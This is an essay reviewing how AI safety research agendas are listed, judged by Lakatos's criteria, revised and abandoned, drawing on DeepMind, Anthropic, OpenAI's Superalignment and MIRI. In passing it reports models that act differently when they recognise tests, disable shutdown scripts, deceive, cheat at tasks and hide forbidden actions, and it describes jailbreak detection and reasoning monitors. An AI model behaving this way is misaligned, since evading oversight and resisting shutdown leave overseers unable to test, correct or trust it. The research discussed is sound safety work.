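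A survey can draw on more people's judgement. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked 53 specialists about 105 technical research areas, with each specialist rating some of the areas for importance and tractability. According to the conference abstract, the most promising included tests of specific dangerous capabilities (such as weapons, cyberattacks and deception), research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents. IAPS cited the survey in its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research.

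The sample is small for so many areas. If each specialist had rated a fifth of them, an area would have received about 11 ratings on average, and two or three enthusiasts could have moved it far up the ranking. An average can also hide disagreement, since an area that every specialist rates 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half rate 5 and half rate 1. A funder should treat the two areas differently, because the specialists may be split over a claim that somebody could test.

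A ranking also depends on the criterion used. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks work on AI security by importance and separately by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective items are shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents. The most important ones tend to require joint action by governments and companies, or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. A government minister and someone with a small grant could both follow these rankings and choose quite different work.

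UK AISI aims for its research to have an effect by informing policymakers in Britain and abroad, turning findings into standards and protocols, and testing companies' models and suggesting improvements. It doesn't score its research areas, and its agenda is organised by type of risk, much like a problem list, but a reader can ask which of these routes any project serves. The Singapore Consensus could have explained how each of its research directions should have an effect without its contributors first agreeing on how AI will develop.

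### Reconstructing agendas from outside

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists agendas rather than problems. A typical entry includes a summary, a theory of change, related work, some researchers' names, critiques, funders, an estimate of full-time staff and the year's outputs. Many entries also include the general approach, the problems the agenda might help solve, and a "target case", meaning how difficult the agenda's researchers seem to expect alignment to be. The entry for *Pragmatic interpretability*, for example, estimates 30 to 60 staff. Its theory of change is that researchers who work on concrete safety problems will quickly develop useful tools for monitoring and control, but it leaves out who would have to adopt those tools.

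The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. According to their *Methodology*, they collected more than 3,000 links from paper archives, forums and other lists, and used language models to filter and sort them. People then checked the results by hand and kept about 700. Ten friends read the draft, and the reviewers asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. They also had an AI system try to rebuild the categories from the papers, but the results "weren't very good". In 2025 they replaced their main division, between controlling models and understanding them, with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't.

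*Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, counts how many agendas could help with each of 13 problems from a 2023 list by Dalrymple, who later designed Safeguarded AI. An agenda can count towards several problems. In this table, a "pivotal process" is a course of action that would prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may fail in new situations | 29 |
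| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Many different goals lead to self-preservation and gaining resources | 8 |
| A confined AGI might escape | 8 |
| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
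| Humanlike minds or goals may not be safe | 3 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| A pivotal process may need dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| A pivotal process may need plans too complex to understand | 0 |

Some of the low numbers mostly reflect the scope of the review rather than gaps that somebody should fill. The review leaves out policy and strategy, where most people who worry about a rival's unsafe system would work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* explained that the problem now at zero was largely outside its scope. An agenda with three people also counts the same in the table as one with a hundred.

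The reviewers call the problems, approach and target case their "best guess", and researchers have corrected some of the guesses. Alex Altair, who leads a small group working on the theory of agents, told them in 2024 that his research did not belong under the bargaining problem and that its target case was "definitely not worst-case", and the reviewers changed the entry. In 2025 a member of AE Studio, a company in the review, reported worse errors. Three of the company's listed papers had correct links but invented titles, and a listed critique did not exist and had a placeholder as its web address. An invented critique is more serious than a wrong title because it could lead to a group losing its funding. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique, and did not know whether other entries had the same fault.

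The reviewers evidently supplied some of the theories of change as well. The entries for *Inference-time: Steering* and *Inoculation prompting* contain an identical paragraph listing about a dozen assumptions, such as that progress is smooth, that deception is hard for a model to learn, and that alignment is a superficial feature. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Inoculation prompting means asking a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that it does not learn to misbehave in general. Two such different methods are unlikely to need exactly the same assumptions. Inoculation prompting, for example, could be useful even if progress were not smooth.

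The MTAIR team left out agendas with no clear account of success, whereas the Shallow Review included such agendas and reconstructed the theory behind them. This makes the survey more complete, but a critic who attacks a reconstructed theory may be refuting something that nobody working on the agenda believes. And because the theory was fitted to work already under way, it can't explain why people chose that work. The main use of a reconstruction is to prompt a correction. For example, readers learned more about Altair's aims from his reply than from the original entry.

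### What researchers publish

A list of priorities doesn't show what people work on. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, and overtook papers on AI ethics. The mix also changed. The percentages below are theirs, and the approximate numbers of papers are calculated from them.

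| Type of safety research | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (417 papers) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (about 770 papers) |
| Theory of agents | 17.6% (6 papers) | 0.6% (8 papers) |

The number of papers on the theory of agents rose slightly, from six to eight, while their share of safety papers fell almost to nothing. Silva and Oduro's statement that the theory "almost disappeared" is therefore true only of its share. Interpretability also lost share, even though its number of papers grew more than twentyfold. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so a single paper could move a share by three percentage points. The figures show that new researchers went mainly into work on language models, not that anyone abandoned theory.

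The sample covers only the conferences' main tracks, so it leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. This greatly affects the counts for some topics. Silva and Oduro found two papers in six years on AI control, which means getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, while the Shallow Review lists 22 outputs on control from about one year. Silva and Oduro also found only 11 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities, a topic near the top of the IAPS survey. Companies and government institutes publish much of this work themselves, so the low count is not evidence that researchers ignore the experts' advice.

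The definition of safety matters as much as the sample. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition, based on the frameworks that AI companies use, and gave their models only titles and abstracts. Of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety research, Silva and Oduro's first screening put 27 per cent in that category and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. When a second model also judged whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, its agreement with the first was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

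Their main concern is what the field leaves out. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. This is partly because the definition of safety classifies most research on social bias as ethics. But of 254 papers about race, across all categories, only three described the harm in the language of safety. The Singapore note for policymakers also omits discrimination from its seven areas. A list can look comprehensive to everyone who helped write it and still leave out a harm that other researchers have documented for years.

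### The case for lists

The best argument for the Singapore Consensus is that people who disagree about AI can often agree on which questions to study. Someone worried about terrorists using AI and someone worried about a deceptive model both want to know whether a model can hide its abilities during a test. If they first had to agree on which danger was greater, they might never start. Staff of competing companies and of institutions in rival countries put their names to the Consensus's list of problems. They would hardly have done the same for a single theory of how AI will develop, let alone a central plan for the field.

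A document that needs the approval of a hundred people tends to leave out questions that make sense only if one accepts a disputed belief. The case for research on highly reliable agents, for example, depends partly on whether an exact theory of agency is possible, and questions about how to enforce a halt to AI development depend on whether a halt is desirable. Both topics may still be worth pursuing.

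Lists also help newcomers. Someone who knows about robots can start from the cleaning robot example without first forming a view on superintelligence. One reader of the 2024 Shallow Review, who had moved from AI governance to technical research, called having the whole field in one place "game-changing". That is one reader's opinion, but the advantage is plausible, because a newcomer who reads a single agenda sees only the work that fits its assumptions.

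Publishing a list also lets people notice what is missing. Byrnes pointed out that the 2024 review had dropped his topic, brain-like AGI, and the reviewers restored it. An agenda could reasonably leave out brain-like AGI because it doesn't fit the agenda's assumptions, but a survey of the field couldn't leave it out for that reason.

### Deciding what to drop

Adding to a problem list is much easier than shortening it. The Shallow Review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, both because the reviewers searched more thoroughly and because the field grew. Agendas move to its "graveyard" when people stop working on them, not when somebody shows that they should. A contributor can add an item by arguing only that it matters, but removing one requires an argument that other items matter more, and a problem list includes no basis for that comparison.

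Scoring items one at a time helps only if their values are independent. Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects. A test for dishonesty is worth 2 units by itself. A training method that reduces dishonesty is worth 1 by itself, because without the test nobody can tell whether the training worked. Together they are worth 10. An unrelated project on watermarks, which mark text or images as made by AI, is worth 3. A funder who rates the projects separately will choose the watermarks and the test, for a total of 5, instead of the test and the training method, for a total of 10.

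A funder could avoid this mistake without a theory of the whole field if the people who write the list named, for each item, the other items it depends on and a result that would make it unnecessary. Contributors with different beliefs could probably agree on many of these links, just as they agree on questions. They could record any disagreements, so that a funder would know which cuts depend on a disputed belief.

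## When an agenda is revised or abandoned

A funder can drop one item from a problem list without changing the rest. Giving up a belief that supports a whole agenda is a bigger step, and a failed experiment rarely forces researchers to take it. They can blame the experiment, the tool or some minor assumption, and carry on. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos tried to work out when it is reasonable to do so.

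### Lakatos on research programmes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls Lakatos's account of research programmes a radical revision of Karl Popper's test for telling science from non-science. According to Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Popper thought that honest people specify precisely the conditions under which they would give up their position. On the simplest version of this view, scientists should reject a theory as soon as a well-tested observation contradicts it.

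Lakatos objected that no experiment tests a theory by itself. Suppose astronomers use a radio telescope to locate the satellites of a distant star, and the positions contradict the best theory of gravity. The astronomers relied on a theory of radio optics to calculate those positions, so either theory may be wrong, and logic alone can't determine which. A refuted theory may also be the best one available. Mercury's orbit conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, but scientists rejected the theory only once they had Einstein's.

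Refutations can also turn out to be wrong. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element was a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight, about 35.5, seemed to refute this. A century later, chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, which PhilPapers' *Research Programs* describes as series of theories connected by a shared hard core. The hard core is a set of central claims that researchers decide not to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. When something goes wrong, they may change the protective belt of other assumptions around the core, such as the number of planets. The negative heuristic is the rule against blaming the core, and the positive heuristic is a rough plan for what to try next. Newton,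 for example, began with one planet circling a fixed sun, then let the sun move, then added more planets.

A programme is progressive if changes to its belt lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's motion, but nobody found it. A programme degenerates if its changes only explain away known failures.

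Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. He thought it might recover, so scientists could stay with it as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard with no time limit could never require anyone to stop. Lakatos did think that journals could refuse to publish such work and that foundations could refuse to fund it.

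### What carries over to prevention

The attempt to completely reverse-engineer neural networks fits this description well. Its hard core is the belief that people can break a network's computation down into parts they understand. Its protective belt includes ideas about which parts to use and how to find them. Someone who loses faith in sparse autoencoders can study neurons instead and keep the core.

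A safety agenda also has a deadline. Interpretability researchers might one day understand neural networks completely, but their agenda would still fail if they got there after a catastrophe. Lakatos had no category for a programme that is right but too late. One of his examples, Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights, could go unresolved for a century because nobody's safety depended on it.

A safety agenda's main prediction is hard to observe, because success means that something does not happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment "an evidence-of-absence problem". A team can't wait to see whether its methods prevent a disaster, so it needs predictions it can check earlier. Without them, nobody can tell whether the programme is progressive.

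Lakatos's distinction between refuting a theory and rejecting it is useful for safety research, where a team may reasonably go on studying a refuted method until it has a better one. But a company that relies on the method to keep a model safe should stop relying on it immediately, even without a replacement, because the company can choose not to run the model.

### The experiments behind Google DeepMind's change

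Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features. The team judged them mainly by how closely they could reconstruct the original activity with a given number of features. Its members later said they had learned little in the first six months about whether the method would make models interpretable. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be, although reducing it looked like progress.

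In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a harder test, detecting prompts from users who wanted help with something harmful. They compared autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a network's internal activity. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with "jailbreaks", additions meant to get round a model's safeguards. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from different sources and included jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The team expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to do better, because they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

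The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means it always ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the original autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than the first probe, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

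The autoencoders did help in one way. Their features revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, which a classifier could have used as a shortcut. The team corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding autoencoders to a set of five standard methods improved results on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had made the front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, with and without autoencoders as an option. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder was chosen on 14 tasks, but adding the option slightly lowered average test performance. It also brought no average gain when examples were scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed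 from the training data, for example by being in another language, autoencoders often did worse than a linear probe.

These two studies aren't independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. One group at Anthropic, though, found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology.

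Smith and colleagues then faced the problem that Lakatos illustrated with the radio telescope. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. They even came to doubt that a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe, the assumption that had made the experiment a test. They did not think their result alone justified a change of direction. They gave autoencoders lower priority because of the whole record, which Lakatos would have recognised as a reasonable way to judge a programme. They reasoned that if the method were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which it performed best.

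### From complete understanding to "pragmatic" work

At that point the team had changed only its protective belt. On 1 December 2025 it went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. It would now work on the problems that mattered most for making AGI go well and suited its skills, whether or not the work looked like traditional interpretability.

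The announcement gives several reasons. Ambitious work had made disappointing progress. Autoencoders still left large errors, and when researchers switched off one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made it hard to see what the first part had done. Newer systems also reason at length and use outside tools, so there is far more to explain. Partial understanding had already produced useful results, such as finding a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

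Models had also begun to deceive people, recognise tests and cheat at tasks, so researchers could study behaviour that had once been hypothetical. The team thought AGI might arrive within two to five years and especially valued work that would be useful by then.

Nanda and colleagues claim that one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good pursuing something other than complete understanding. They do not say that complete understanding is impossible, and they want it to remain "one bet among several". Evidence could support their claim even if the hard core of the old programme were true.

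### A long-term goal and a proxy task

The replacement method starts from a theory of change. Researchers pick a "North Star", a goal that would be a meaningful step towards making AGI go well. Because they usually can't study future systems directly, they then choose a proxy task on a current model. If success on the task wouldn't make them believe they were closer to the North Star, they should choose another task. They try the simplest methods first, such as rewording a prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new methods only when those fail.

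One of the examples in the announcement is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fits the method as follows:

1. The theory of change is that developers need to know how aligned a future model is.
2. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when people test them.
3. The proxy task is to take a current model that behaves better because it recognises a test, and suppress the recognition.

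Sonnet 4.5 had shown a misalignment rate of 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at detecting them. A team led by Jack Lindsey used a steering vector to counteract this ability. Researchers can make such a vector by running a model on two prompts, only one of which suggests a test, and taking the difference in its internal activity. Subtracting the vector while the model works should make it less likely to identify its situation as a test. When the team did this, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. A vector from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

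The 8 per cent figure may be misleading because the vector might include concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they say researchers must check for it. One way would be to train two copies of a model, one that behaves well only during tests and one that always behaves well, and subtract the vector from both. If the second copy also started to misbehave, the vector would be the cause.

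A proxy task can also lose its connection to the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that planned its deception carefully.

In one DeepMind project, the simplest methods were enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

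### The case for keeping the older aim

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within a week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer several false assumptions at once. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be either honest or scheming.

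Gao's other argument is that a developer who knows why a safety method works can tell which changes in future systems would break it, while one who has only seen it work cannot tell when it might stop. DeepMind's approach relies on retesting each method on new models, which works only if the tests remain informative.

Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can, for example, replace a network's real activity with activity predicted from their explanations and see whether the network still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers must use weaker ones, on which Gao sees great progress. A well-known explanation from 2022 of how a model completes one type of sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity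 with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

That comparison favours the new method, because the team trained models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. Lakatos wanted programmes to make predictions like this. If it comes true for a large model, the programme will look progressive. If researchers can explain only models they design for the purpose, they may still learn a great deal, but not much about the systems people use.

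One reader doubted that "full understanding" was achievable, since a model contains far more detail than a person could hold in mind. The reader also asked how Gao's approach differed from pragmatic work if good partial explanations would be enough. Another reader thought the ambitious approach could achieve more, because a model trained against a simple detector may learn to evade it.

Later evidence somewhat supports Gao's position. The 2026 evidence that individual neurons are often readable makes one of the obstacles DeepMind listed less serious, and Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as trained methods do. DeepMind's decision may still have been right, because its team had to judge where its time would do the most good in 2025.

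### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic had been the best-known supporter of the ambitious aim. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared that aim to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and said recent breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that the priorities of the company's team had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

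Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. The first is that people have often caught problems by reading what a model writes as it reasons, and this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

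The two companies moved in the same direction for partly different reasons. DeepMind's team had been impressed by how much it could learn from models' written reasoning. Anthropic's team expects that reasoning to become less informative, which makes methods for examining a model's internals more urgent. If Anthropic is right, DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first is still sensible, but those methods will fail more often.

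### Superalignment and MIRI

OpenAI announced its Superalignment programme in July 2023. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, mainly by building an automated alignment researcher. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

In December 2023 the team reported that a strong model trained on the imperfect answers of a much weaker one often did better than the weaker model. This early result offered some hope that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Five months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported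 that the team never received its promised share of computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

Nothing in this account of how Superalignment ended is evidence against automating alignment research. The idea looks better now than it did then, because Claude Sonnet 5 repaired many of another model's alignment failures in 2026.

MIRI gave up its technical research in stages. In 2017 it started a new line of work alongside its theory of agents, and in 2018 it decided to keep most of the results private. In December 2020 it announced that the new work had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it ranked its priorities as policy, communications and research. It said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public and governments had become more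 willing to discuss the danger. It now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI kept its central belief that misaligned superintelligence would be disastrous and that alignment is extremely hard, but gave up hope that researchers could solve the problem in time. Its failure to find a solution is consistent with alignment being hard, but also with a poor choice of approach or too few people. Because MIRI had kept the work private, outsiders could not judge which explanation was best. Secrecy has this drawback even when there are good reasons for it.

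### Three causes of change

How these changes should affect other researchers depends on the reasons for them. Evidence against an assumption matters to everyone who shares it. The results on sparse autoencoders gave other teams a reason to compare their tools with linear probes. Anthropic's evidence about written reasoning should concern any company that relies on such reasoning for monitoring, even if it does no interpretability research.

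Lack of progress is weaker evidence against an agenda, because it depends on how much effort people made, how well they chose their methods and how long they can wait. It was the main reason MIRI changed its agenda and a large part of why DeepMind stopped pursuing full understanding. A team with a new idea or more time can reasonably continue where another has stopped.

Changes in funding or management, like those at OpenAI, test the part of an agenda's theory of change that assumes an organisation will keep paying for the work, though they may provide no evidence about the research itself. Superalignment's plan depended on that assumption as much as on any technical claim.

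The causes of a change in agenda are hard to separate from outside, because readers mostly depend on the reasons a team gives. A team might describe a loss of funding as a change of strategy, or blame management for slow progress. DeepMind's team says that it has a lot of autonomy and that proving its usefulness to Google was not why it changed direction. It also supported its case with published experiments that others can repeat.

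### Stating the end in advance

The main public statements of these agendas said little about what would end them.

| Agenda | Condition stated beforehand | What brought the change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders | They should help with a practical task, ideally more than simpler methods | Poor results on that task and in other studies |
| DeepMind's complete reverse-engineering | None specific | Slow progress and better opportunities |
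| Superalignment | A four-year deadline | A dispute over priorities and resources in the first year |
| MIRI's technical research | None specific | Slow progress and a new opening in policy |
| Anthropic's complete understanding | None specific | More urgent uses for interpretability |

DeepMind's autoencoder team came closest to having a stopping rule, but it set the condition only after a large investment and treated a poor result as one piece of evidence rather than an automatic reason to stop. Superalignment's deadline would have forced a review in 2027. OpenAI did not say what the Superalignment team should do if it never received the promised computing power, which turned out to be a more urgent question than the deadline.

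Shorter-term goals are easier to state precisely. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a level of confidence ("moderate") and a measure of success for the red-teaming goal that the company completed in October. Its internal method had to find at least as many ways past the safeguards as all participants in its public reward scheme combined. Even this goal doesn't include a result that would lead Anthropic to give up on safeguards of that kind.

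Lakatos's objections to Popper suggest how to write a better rule for a whole agenda. A single failed experiment should not end it, because the fault may lie elsewhere. But the number of repairs should have a limit. The imaginary institute will give up its demand for internal evidence if the lie detector fails its first test and then fails again after each of two redesigns. Suppose the director starts with a 0.5 chance that a workable detector exists. If one does, each version has a 0.5 chance of passing, and if not, each has a 0.05 chance of passing by luck. After one failure the chance that a workable detector exists falls to about 0.34, and after three it is

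0.5 × 0.5³ / (0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.95³) ≈ 0.13.

This calculation assumes that the three results are independent, but a mistake by the colleagues who trained the test models could make all three versions fail. The institute should therefore use a different set of test models for at least one attempt. It should also compare the detector with the simplest alternative each time, since a company has little reason to use a detector that passes but does no better than spot checks.

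### Auditing uncertainty

In July 2026, Navaie published a proposed code of eight principles for research that makes claims about safety. The code would make researchers write down more of what they don't know. One principle calls for a structured register of uncertainties and a numerical statement of the remaining risk. Another calls for independent verification. Assessors would score papers on a three-level scale, and graded disclosure would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details. The code does not certify that an AI system is safe.

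The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. In a pilot, Navaie alone assessed ten alignment papers. Nine discussed limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. In a separate audit, eight papers scored near zero on structured accounts of uncertainty. The audit's assessors agreed well (0.79 after correcting for chance), so people can apply the scoring consistently. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two assessors, is under way.

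The scores are low partly because of what the code measures. Other teams usually replicate a finding after it is published, so a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results. Few researchers had any reason to include a register of uncertainties, since no journal or funder required one. The scores show that registers are rare, but not that papers with one would be more reliable.

A register could still have helped with some of these decisions. In early 2024, DeepMind's team might have recorded there that nobody knew what level of reconstruction error would make an autoencoder useful. A reviewer could then have asked for a practical test months earlier. The register would not have helped Superalignment unless it also covered funding and management, which research papers seldom discuss.

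The proposal deals with individual claims, which is its main limitation for agendas. A team can list an uncertainty honestly in every paper and never say what it will do if the answer is unfavourable. Each entry in the register would need to name the later projects that depend on the answer and the result that would end them. CGIAR's experience with theories of change suggests that many teams would still fill in these entries badly. Navaie includes safeguards against gaming the scores and plans further validation. That validation could usefully test whether teams that keep registers abandon failing work sooner than teams that don't.

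## Curiosity-led research and the division of labour in the field

A researcher who writes a theory of change and keeps a register of uncertainties has to say what her project is for and what could undermine it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks this way of reasoning steers people away from the most important research. He argued this in December 2025 in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its turn to more practical work.

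### The case against a theory of change

Ngo objected to how the team had reasoned. Its members had asked which work would have the most impact, which suited their skills and which could pay off within about ten years. He thought important science more often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans that might succeed within a decade.

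The uses of a discovery often depend on concepts that the discovery introduces, so nobody can describe them beforehand. Funders who insist on a description will choose work whose uses people can already see. Ngo feared that the next generation of safety researchers would give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence before they knew what they were giving up. He thought MIRI and Paul Christiano had at least known what progress towards that understanding would feel like.

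Ngo developed the argument in a 2026 series of essays, *What just happened?* The second part, *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, adds that people who justify research by its consequences easily fool themselves. The future could go many ways, so a researcher attached to a project can usually imagine a future in which it helps. One of his examples is WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, while a team there was building it, and remembers John Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Ngo believes that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and the launch of ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

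The WebGPT episode is some evidence that a theory of change can serve as an excuse. It is weaker evidence that researchers would do better without one, because the problem was that WebGPT's causal chain stopped too early. The X-risk sheet includes a question about how a project could speed up capabilities, and an honest answer for WebGPT would have mentioned that a more useful model attracts investment. A reader of the essays offered a simpler explanation for the field's record, that capabilities were much easier to improve than alignment.

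### What Ngo and Shah still disagree about

Ngo's original comment called much of the field "marginalist", meaning that it looked for modest improvements and no longer tried to solve the problem. Rohin Shah, first author of DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from such improvements, so anyone who thinks they could be enough should generally favour them. Nanda agreed. He doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thinks modest methods can reduce the risk a great deal. He thinks a big conceptual shift might reduce it further, but searching for one might waste a lot of time.

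Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist", because he had used it for two different groups. One has stopped trying to make models more aligned and instead gathers evidence that might persuade politicians or company leaders. The other still works on making models more aligned, but as engineers. Ngo wants more people to approach alignment as scientists, with research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence and that people would know in advance to be sound. He classed nearly all of Shah's examples, such as AI control and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, as engineering. Shah maintained his claim in the new terms, but pointed out that "engineering" now covered much of what universities call science.

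Shah had also assumed that Ngo expected everyone to die unless somebody worked out a deep theory of intelligence. Ngo said he did not expect this and put the chance of such a disaster below 50 per cent. Shah found this combination of views odd. He thinks that if the outcome is that uncertain, many ordinary improvements should be able to change it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether engineering work lowers risk on average. Ngo said that only the theory of agents and the reverse-engineering of neural networks seemed robustly good to him. He could not tell whether RLHF, evaluations and almost all governance work were good, bad or neutral. He thought engineering might succeed, but only with luck. Shah thinks any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, but he expects the field as a whole to lower risk substantially.

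Suppose a project has an 80% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by one. On average it lowers the risk by 1.4 points, so Shah would approve it. Ngo might reject it because he doubts the numbers, or because he wants people to avoid work that could easily backfire, even if it lowers the risk on average. Shah raised both possibilities, but the exchange did not settle which was right.

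To call research "robustly good" is to make a claim about its consequences. Ngo justifies this claim in *What just happened?* by arguing that the best scientific theories apply far beyond the cases that inspired them, so they should still help when AI is very different. That is a theory of change, though a very general one. He therefore objects mostly to demands for a detailed account of how research will help and for early results.

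### Newton, penicillin and atomic physics

Newton, Darwin and Alan Turing could not have foreseen what others would do with their work. Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in mathematical logic and received little attention at first, but it became a foundation of computer science.

Readers of Ngo's essays offered counterexamples in which researchers pursued a practical goal. Norman Borlaug set out to raise crop yields and did so by experiment. Penicillin was discovered by accident, but the chemists and doctors who spent years turning it into a drug knew what it was for.

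The history of the steam engine partly supports each side. One reader pointed out that working engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's engine relied on Joseph Black's research on heat. Watt wrote that Black's theory had not suggested his improvements, although Black's knowledge and example as an experimenter had helped. In 1824 Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics while trying to work out how efficient an engine could be, so a practical question led to fundamental science.

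These cases show that some great discoveries had uses nobody could have stated beforehand, but not that curiosity-led research does better on average, because people remember the curious researchers who succeeded. A fair comparison would include those who followed their curiosity for a lifetime and found nothing.

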